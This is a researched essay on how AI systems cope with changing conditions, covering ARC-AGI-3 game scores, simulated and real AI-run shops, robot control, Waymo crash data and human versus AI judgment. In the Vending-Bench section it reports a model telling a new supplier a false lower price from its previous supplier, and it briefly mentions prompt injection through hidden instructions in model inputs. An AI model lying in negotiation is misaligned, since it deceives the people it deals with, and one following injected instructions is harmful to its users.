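Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that continual learning "merely delays collapse" in medicine, finance and policy, because the conditions the model adapts to keep changing. Updates require outcomes from the new conditions, which may arrive only after the model has failed. Each update can also change predictions for the same patient, which undermines doctors' trust, and regulators struggle to approve a system that keeps changing. Fraudsters can deliberately provoke an update and then exploit the transition. Lukas instead recommends simple models built on expert knowledge.

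Lukas's evidence includes predictions of death in 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 in a later period. A simple regression scored between 0.716 and 0.739 throughout. Lukas judges the regression better because its score declined less. But the network's worst score after the shift was 0.740, slightly above the regression's best. Much of the network's decline may also be ordinary overfitting, since almost any large network scores higher on its training data. Neither model was updated, so the comparison can't show whether updating would have helped.

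His argument about late outcomes is stronger, and the switching coin shows how much it depends on the delay. If the forecaster knows for certain which state the coin was in one toss ago, she can predict the more likely side with 86% confidence. If her information is 20 tosses old, she can be only 55% confident, because the coin has had 20 chances to switch. Updating helps when outcomes become known faster than conditions change. Deaths in intensive care usually become known within days or weeks, while a lender may wait years to learn which loans will fail. Changing conditions are therefore a reason to measure the delay before deciding whether to update. The recency heuristic, which only follows the latest value, recovers from a lasting shift in the mean after one period.

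A simple, fixed model isn't safe from change either, because its average can go out of date. But frequent updates don't guarantee success, as the 12,000-feature stock market model's results after 1975 show.

In-context learning and retrieval answer some of Lukas's other objections. A hospital can add a new treatment guideline to a model's input on the day it takes effect, before any patient outcomes are available. The weights stay as the regulator approved them, though predictions can still change with the input. Fraud remains a problem, because someone who controls part of the input can make the model adapt to a change that never happened. Genewein and colleagues note that the ability to adapt quickly from context probably also makes models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

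## How well do AI agents cope with unfamiliar and changing environments?

The best AI agents now learn unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than a typical person, but they still lose money when they run real businesses. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Unlike a forecaster, it can experiment, for example by pressing a button to find out what it does. But its mistakes can also leave it worse off, because it can't recover money it spends on the wrong inventory.

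### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 hand-designed puzzle games that test how agents handle novelty. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, says the agent is "never told the objective nor provided instructions". It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. According to *VISTA* (2026), which describes an agent for such games, the levels of a game share basic mechanics, but later levels add new objects, layouts or constraints. An agent therefore has to keep learning after solving the first level.

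ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent earns (h/a)² for the level, up to a maximum of 1.15, and nothing if it doesn't finish. In the full formula, which *Schema* (2026) sets out, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has three levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. An agent that takes 20 actions on the first level and 40 on the second, but never finishes the third, scores

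(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/(1 + 2 + 3) = 25%.

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns only 1% for the level, so trying everything scores badly. That strategy made more sense in an early preview of the test. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview's organizers ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game.

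The table shows some scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. It also gives scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which a model infers a static puzzle's rule from a few examples.

| Model | Date (2026) | Static puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Games (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
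| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-5.6 could infer rules from examples that someone else had chosen, but it did badly when it had to produce its own examples by acting. Part of the difficulty for models of that period may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five ARC-AGI-3 games converted to text, with the logic kept as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than any model in the table, cleared every level of all five text versions.

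Much of GPT-6's improvement came from better memory. ARC Prize tested its largest version, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its task). The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the other. ARC Prize first reported scores from the second harness with this model, so the fairer figure to compare with the July models is probably 62.7%, which is still twice Opus 5's score.

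With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize doesn't publish these games, so Astra can't have memorized the solutions. Its developers may have trained it on the 25 public games or imitations of them. That would teach it how such games tend to work without revealing the rules of a new one, much as training on switching sequences prepares a network for new switches.

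### What went wrong in earlier models

ARC Prize also publishes its game logs, including the models' reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces the failures of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 failed in four steps:

1. It clicked, saw the result, and wrongly concluded that clicking teleports the character it controls.
2. The first level was forgiving enough for this theory to work, and Opus cleared it in 37 actions.
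3. The second level required the real mechanic, which is to push shapes into matching targets.
4. Opus kept clicking, now on the theory that a click fills a target, and never recovered.

Winning the first level should not have made Opus more confident in its theory. If a player is as likely to win with the wrong theory as with the right one, then by Bayes' rule the win is not evidence for either.

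In another game, ar25, Opus identified by its fourth step that objects move in mirror image. The second level added a mirror line that the player can move. Opus discovered this only at step 227, and then pursued made-up rules about punching holes instead of acting on the discovery.

Both models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout. But Opus committed to one theory too early, while GPT-5.5 often kept considering other ideas after finding the right one. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of problem as a trade-off between stability and adaptivity. It recommends a fast process that keeps an agent working towards its current goal and a slow one that revises the goal when failures persist. A forecaster does something similar when she keeps the old mean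 until an observation falls implausibly far from it.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have largely overcome these weaknesses in ARC-AGI-3. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, then added rules for combat and later a model of the guards' patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 needed a check like this in ka59, where it didn't notice that its theory was wrong because it had won the level.

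### Running a simulated shop

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety startup Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep a business going for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, which costs $2 a day. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weekday, season, weather and price. Deliveries can arrive late, suppliers can cheat or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds.

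An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best models earn roughly a quarter of that, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model (September 2026) | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
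| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The human figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, so it sets a higher standard than the median player does in ARC-AGI-3. It would also be useful to compare the models with a fixed rule, such as restocking whatever sold last week and reordering from the cheapest reliable supplier. If such a rule also earned $15,000, the models' skill at negotiation and planning would be adding little.

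Newer models don't always earn more. Fable 5.1 came out after Opus 5 but made less than half as much. The best models have become less likely to lose track over a long run. A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs reports that the top performers keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout. But models still misremember prices "all the time", so Andon Labs had to set aside many false statements when it searched the logs for lies.

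Competition makes the environment harder because rivals react to what the agent does. In a version with several machines at one location, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 competed against one another in four games. GPT-6 Sol won three, but its average balance was $10,530, 27% less than when it ran a machine alone.

### Running a real business

Agents do worse with real customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that in the first phase the model could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but its mistakes and exploitable discounts added up to a loss. The second phase went better after the researchers introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. They made these changes together, so it's unclear which of them helped. An agent running a similar kiosk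 in the Wall Street Journal's offices started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Andon Labs later put a Gemini-based agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, which it has run since April 2026 with human staff and a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how Mona secured permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that, because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, it loses the record of old orders and acts as if it had never placed them.

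In San Francisco, an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the relevant record in its memory but didn't look it up. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, recounts what happened:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff.
2. It lost track of the policy over the following months.
3. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna sent warnings and arranged more training, but took no contractual action.
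4. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to reconsider whether the worker was a good fit.
5. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Neither business had made a profit as of the latest reports, from August for the shop and November for the café. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

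With so few customers, an agent also can't learn much from experience. Suppose a café averages ten purchases a day and a price cut raises this to twelve. If customers arrive independently, the variance of daily purchases is about equal to their average. Over n days at each price, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(10/n + 12/n). This error doesn't fall to half the true difference of two purchases until n reaches 22. The manager would therefore need about three weeks at each price to distinguish the improvement from chance, and by then the weather or the season may have changed.

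In December 2026 Andon Labs published Make Me a Million-Bench, a test of newer models. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each had to invent and launch five online businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each. They got no human help and could not send unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money. *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports average losses of $89 for Astra's businesses, $203 for Fable's and $256 for Gemini's. Astra came first because it spent so little, although it sold nothing. Fable's businesses made 11 sales and Gemini's made one.

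The simple rule of not starting a business would have beaten all of them. But few people could build a profitable company from nothing in 77 hours either, and the agents had almost no feedback to learn from, since the 15 businesses made only 12 sales in total. The test shows that the models couldn't find customers quickly, but not whether they would adapt well once they had some.

### Controlling a robot

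Controlling a robot tests whether models can transfer their abilities to a task far from their usual work with text and code. Anthropic found that newer language models are much better than older ones at adjusting their strategies and turning what they see into suitable actions. But even the leading models can't control a humanoid robot without a pretrained controller, a smaller program already trained to turn commands into movements.

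Language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but they can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. This fits the stable-world principle fairly well. The physics of walking stays the same, so a specialized program can learn it from a great deal of practice, while the language model decides what to do in an unfamiliar room.

A simulated test called RoboColiseum had a similar result. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% overall and GPT-6 Astra 76.0%. Language models beat specialized robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but all four language models did worse than the best specialized program at complicated movements such as opening doors or pouring.

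Memory mattered here too. In one experiment, the robot had to put blocks into a box, with four different layouts. The system succeeded with all four when it had a record of its earlier actions, but with only two without it. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

An AI agent's decision can be good but come too late to help. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that control robots, points out that these models are slow to issue commands because reasoning takes time and internet connections add delay. A model that needs several seconds to respond can steer a robot around a chair that someone has moved, but it can't react in time to stop the robot from slipping on a wet floor.

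### Does software count as a stable world?

Wang and colleagues note that software engineering is one of the fields where agents have made celebrated progress. One task in this field is porting a program, which means rewriting it in another programming language without changing what it does.

Porting a program is close to a stable-world task in Gigerenzer's sense. The original program defines what the new one should do, and it doesn't have to change while the agent works. The agent can run both on the same input and compare the results. Like chess, the task is well-defined but far too large for anyone to compute a perfect solution. A successful port is therefore good evidence that an agent can handle large, well-defined tasks, but weak evidence that it can handle unexpected change.

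Automatic tests make a world checkable, meaning that the agent can find out quickly and easily whether an action worked, but they don't make it stable. A world can have one of these properties without the other. The rock around a store of nuclear waste may hardly change for 10,000 years, but nobody can check now whether the store will hold that long. A website that changes its layout every day is unstable, but an agent that orders something from it can see at once whether the order went through. Checking also reduces the need for prediction, because an agent that can try five solutions and keep the one that works doesn't have to know beforehand which one that is. This is harder in the café, where each attempt takes weeks and costs money.

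Tests help an agent most when it can run them during its work, because without a failing test it has to work out for itself what is missing. Benchmarks usually hold some tests back until the end, and agents often fail some of them. Vals AI asks models to build complete web applications and then tests whether the applications do what users need. Fable 5.2 leads with 83.5%, but no model consistently builds applications that pass every test. On Google's benchmark for Android apps, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* shows that on 11 November 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40% of 30 tasks, and its attempts got 81% of the way on average.

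### How open-ended are these tests?

ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics and goals of its games are deterministic and closed-ended, so each game is a small world to the person who programmed it. But Gigerenzer's definition depends on what the decision maker knows, and a new player knows neither the possible states nor the consequences of its actions. The player therefore faces uncertainty in his sense, and the near-perfect scores are evidence that a complex algorithm can handle such uncertainty better than a typical person.

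Supporters of the stable-world principle can reply that the rules, once discovered, mostly still apply. New levels add rules more often than they reverse old ones, and players can take the change of level as a sign to expect something new. A harder test would reverse a rule mid-level without warning and measure how many actions people and models take to detect the change. Opus 4.7's long delay in ar25 suggests that older models would do badly. GPT-6 Astra's habit of comparing predictions with results should help it, but its ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure how much.

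Vending-Bench 2 includes unannounced changes, such as a trusted supplier closing, but its designers chose which kinds of trouble to include and which consequences count. For example, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. A real supplier might check the claim, refuse to deal with the shop again or tell others, but the benchmark scores only the bank balance after one year.

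Wang and colleagues apply a law from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby to this problem. Under this law, a controller can fully cancel out disturbances only if it has at least as many distinct responses as there are distinct disturbances. If a shop can suffer eight kinds of trouble and its manager has four responses, at least 8/4 = 2 outcomes remain, so the manager can't keep the result constant. Web access and the ability to write programs give language models an enormous range of responses. But nobody can count the disturbances in an open-ended world, so designers can't know whether the range is large enough.

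A test with a fixed score can still be open-ended. Profit is a fixed score, but no one can list everything that might affect it, so the real shops are the most open-ended of these tests. The agents also do worst in them, but none of the failures above came from an unforeseeable event. Mona reordered supplies it already had, Luna didn't consult its own attendance policy, and the online businesses attracted hardly any customers. Agents with these weaknesses would lose money even if nothing around them changed.

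## Can driverless cars handle events missing from their training data?

Gigerenzer predicted that cars would drive themselves only in restricted areas, and so far he has been right. But inside those areas, the cars cope with human drivers better than he expected. Crash statistics mostly measure ordinary driving, so it is harder to tell how well the cars handle events missing from their training data.

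In his interview with Fractal, Gigerenzer predicted that Level 5 cars would not arrive, because human drivers are unpredictable and AI deals badly with uncertainty. On the car industry's scale of automation, a Level 5 car could drive under all conditions. A Level 4 car also needs no human driver, but it works only under certain conditions, such as inside a mapped area. Gigerenzer expected Level 4 to spread, but thought it "requires a stable environment and humans that are more predictable". He suggested that people might eventually no longer be allowed to drive.

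### Where driverless cars run

Level 5 cars still do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American insurers fund. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest Level 4 service in the United States. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

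Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them in the San Francisco area (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The service areas of 12 regions on Herger's list total about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04% of the land in the United States. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). These service areas are small but have a lot of traffic. In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

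The cars have driven few miles on freeways, and none of the cities in Waymo's safety data gets much snow. When a car can't identify something with confidence, it can also send a request to a remote agent, who gives information or advice but does not drive the car. Waymo says this happens in "certain challenging or uncommon situations" but does not include the number of requests in its safety data. That number would be useful because events missing from the training data might prompt such requests.

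### How long is the tail?

Engineers call these events the long tail. Each kind, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a horse on the road, is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet encounters one of them every day.

Engineers can use a fleet's incident log to estimate how often new kinds of incident will occur. Suppose they have sorted 1,000 incidents into kinds, and 120 of the incidents are the only one of their kind. They can use the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, to predict that about 120/1,000 = 12% of new incidents will be of a kind not yet in the log. The reasoning is that an incident picked at random from the log has a 12% chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have looked new if it had happened after all the others.

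As the log grows, this share usually falls, but the number of new kinds of incident may not. A fleet with 1,000 incidents a month and a 12% share has 120 new kinds of incident a month. If the fleet grows tenfold, to 10,000 incidents a month, and the share drops to 3%, it has 300.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort incidents into kinds. The tail looks shorter if they count all school bus incidents as one kind than if they separate those on divided roads from those on undivided roads. The estimate also assumes that new incidents come from the same distribution as the old ones. That assumption fails when the company opens in a new city or the streets change, so the estimate is least reliable in the situations that worry Gigerenzer.

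The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has never happened. If the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of seeing no events in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. If nobody had died in a crash with one of them, the upper bound would be 3/271.3 million, or 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles. The national rate in 2025 was 1.10, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. So even no deaths would not quite have shown that the cars are less deadly than average. The average is also falling, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for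 the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance needed from 273 to 303 million miles.

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, though the company may not be to blame. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and a fleet needs about 430 million miles to show that its death rate is below the 2025 national rate. With two deaths, the 3 becomes 6.30, and the fleet needs about 570 million miles. The national rate is a crude benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

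By the same rule, a strange event that Waymo's cars have never met could still happen once every 90 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's disclosures to give a total of 170.7 million miles for the company's four main areas at the end of 2025. By June, those areas had added 92 million more. At that pace, an event the cars have never met could happen twice a year.

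### What the crash data show

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to judge their record on less severe crashes. The table gives figures through June 2026 for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
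| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human figures come from police records of crashes on roads other than freeways in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32% of the total, that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo used the same methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

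The IIHS study is valuable because Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result, did not conduct it. IIHS researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

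Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much this matters for driverless cars in general. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes involving human drivers, but in only 28% of the driverless ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This doesn't undo Waymo's result, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction.

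The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage insurance claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars alone over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. Waymo has not published a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A driver who never gets drunk or looks at a phone will avoid many crashes without being good at handling unexpected events. Waymo's biggest gains fit this explanation because they are in common types of crashes. Its cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers, and 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404. Crash rates also exclude some failures, because a car can do the wrong thing in an unusual situation without hitting anyone.

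### Stopped school buses

Gigerenzer told Fractal that children recognize school buses after seeing one or a few, while deep networks need thousands of pictures and can still mistake horizontal yellow stripes for a bus. Waymo's cars have had a different kind of trouble with school buses.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta failed to do so, and the Austin school district then documented 19 cases of its own, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its new software was good enough. Waymo had installed that software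 between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 cars. By then The Washington Times (2025) was reporting at least three more incidents in Austin.

The clearest account of a single case is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the agency that investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin met an oncoming school bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting, and there was no crash.

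The car was right to stop, and the mistake came from the person assigned to help with difficult cases. Better recognition of buses might not have prevented it. The car might have stayed where it was if it had given more weight to the flashing lights it detected and less to the person's answer.

NHTSA is now examining whether the software fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a query into 2,895 cars in November 2026. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), while Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The timing of the incidents is evidence against the fix, but it isn't conclusive, because the fleet has driven so many miles since November 2025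 that most incidents could date from after the fix even if it had made them rarer per mile.

Human drivers break this rule too. Austin's schools reported thousands of such violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Nobody can tell which kind of driver does worse without knowing how many times each met a stopped bus.

This can hardly be called an event missing from the training data, since school buses stop on American streets every school day. Waymo's engineers knew the cars were breaking the rule and had written a fix, but incidents continued, so covering a case once does not mean covering all its variations.

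### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm first. So many requests came in at once that the agents fell behind, and cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

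Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question an hour to 20 agents, who can each answer one a minute. The agents can handle 1,200 questions an hour, so they keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to three per car, the cars send 3,000 questions an hour and the queue grows. Cars waiting for an answer send no new questions, so the queue stops growing once 600 cars are stuck, when the other 400 send only the 1,200 an hour that the agents can answer.

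The cars could handle a dark traffic light, which was a known case, but their designers had not prepared for thousands at the same time. The Good-Turing estimate would have missed this problem because it counts kinds of incident, and each incident was of a known kind.

Waymo responded with an update that alerts cars to local power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This resembles retrieval, since the car gets information that its cameras can't supply. Waymo also improved its emergency plans.

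### Can foundation models fill the gaps?

Driving companies now use foundation models in two ways. One is to put a vision-language model, trained on pictures and text from far outside driving, into the car's software. In 2024 Waymo built an experimental system called EMMA on Google's Gemini, which takes in camera images and written instructions and produces the path the car should follow. Waymo's later design pairs a fast system that combines the sensors with a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. Burning cars, for example, are rare in training drives but common on the internet. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the fast system may find enough room to pass, while the slower model can signal that turning round would be wiser.

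The published evidence that this helps is encouraging but limited. EMMA planned 6.7% better when it reasoned in words before choosing a path. The chip maker Nvidia reported that a similar model, Alpamayo-R1, did up to 12% better on difficult cases than a version that only predicted the path. Neither figure is a crash rate, and Waymo's crash data can't settle the matter because they combine all versions of its software.

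The other use is simulation. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model, a program that generates scenes as the car's cameras and laser sensors would record them. It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a huge range of videos, so it can produce scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can run the driving software through a scene, see what it does wrong, change it and try again.

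In an older kind of simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those scenes were based on real crashes. With an invented scene, engineers also have to trust that the simulated elephant moves like a real one, and someone has to think of including an elephant. A generator makes it easy to test a thousand versions of the school bus or the dark traffic light, but it won't necessarily produce a scene in which all the lights fail together.

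### Adaptation, coverage or restriction?

Most of the success seems to come from covering more cases inside a restricted area. Waymo chooses which streets its cars drive on and tests each new version of its software before release. When the cars made mistakes in Austin or San Francisco, engineers changed the software for the whole fleet, a form of adaptation that happens after the failure and takes people weeks or months. The cars may also benefit from the learned ability to adapt within a single input, which language models show, but there is no public evidence that separates its effect from those of the other measures.

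The cars also have a simple fallback rule, which is to stop, and they can follow it without identifying the object ahead. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Some of the stationary driverless cars were probably just waiting for passengers. A rule like this can protect a complex system from gaps in its training as long as standing still is safe, but during the power cut, stopping caused problems of its own.

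Gigerenzer was right that driverless cars would need restrictions, but so far he has been wrong that people would have to become more predictable. Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with human drivers, and they have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The restrictions limit only where the cars go, so everyone else can behave as before. Whether that makes a city street a stable world depends on how one defines stability.

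If the cars succeed mostly because their training data covers the situations they meet, they should do worse for a while in each new kind of place. There is no sign of this in Atlanta's injury crashes, which were 87% below the human rate after 8.6 million miles, but that figure is based on only about seven crashes. The school bus investigation also began in Atlanta. Denver, which opened to the public in September 2026, will be a harder test because it gets real snow.

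## Do people still judge better than AI when events have no precedent?

There is no good evidence that people in general judge better than AI when events have no precedent, though few studies have tested this directly. On questions about real future events, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. But someone first has to write those questions and define the possible answers, and people may still be better at that.

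### Three arguments for a lasting human advantage

Gigerenzer argues that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, because our ancestors often had to act on little data in situations they had never met. Complex algorithms need plenty of data and a future that resembles it, so people should keep an advantage wherever data are scarce or the future is different. According to the notes to El Podcast's interview, he also expects people to remain essential for oversight, judgment and creativity.

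People seem to learn language from far less data than language models do. In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years. Language models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. But this doesn't show that people judge better under uncertainty. Evolution favours minds that are good enough to survive, and living in small bands of hunter-gatherers did little to prepare people for tasks like predicting an election. Language models also learn from what people wrote about past surprises, so they may pick up some of the strategies people use to handle them.

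Kay and King argue that under radical uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes, so nobody can calculate the best decision. People can still ask what is going on, build a story that explains the facts, and change it when new facts don't fit. Kay and King conclude that good decisions then depend more on narrative judgment than on probabilities. This argument supports a lasting human advantage over AI only if machines can't build and revise such stories well.

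*Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, defends a weaker version of that assumption. It describes a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what could have caused it. He also has to notice which facts he lacks, choose between conflicting rules of thumb, and check that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues argue that current AI is weak at managing its own strategies in this way. But they propose ways to train and test the skill, so they don't treat the human advantage as permanent.

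Felin and Holweg make the boldest argument. It has four premises:

1. A language model learns statistical associations from what people have already written.
2. Its statements about the future can't go beyond what those associations imply.
3. New knowledge often begins with a belief that runs against the existing evidence.
4. People can form such beliefs, work out what would have to be true, and run experiments that produce new data.

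Felin and Holweg conclude that people can discover things that AI can't, using heavier-than-air flight as their example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and concluded that people couldn't either. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed. Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Felin and Holweg argue that the Wright brothers believed in flight even though no rational Bayesian should have.

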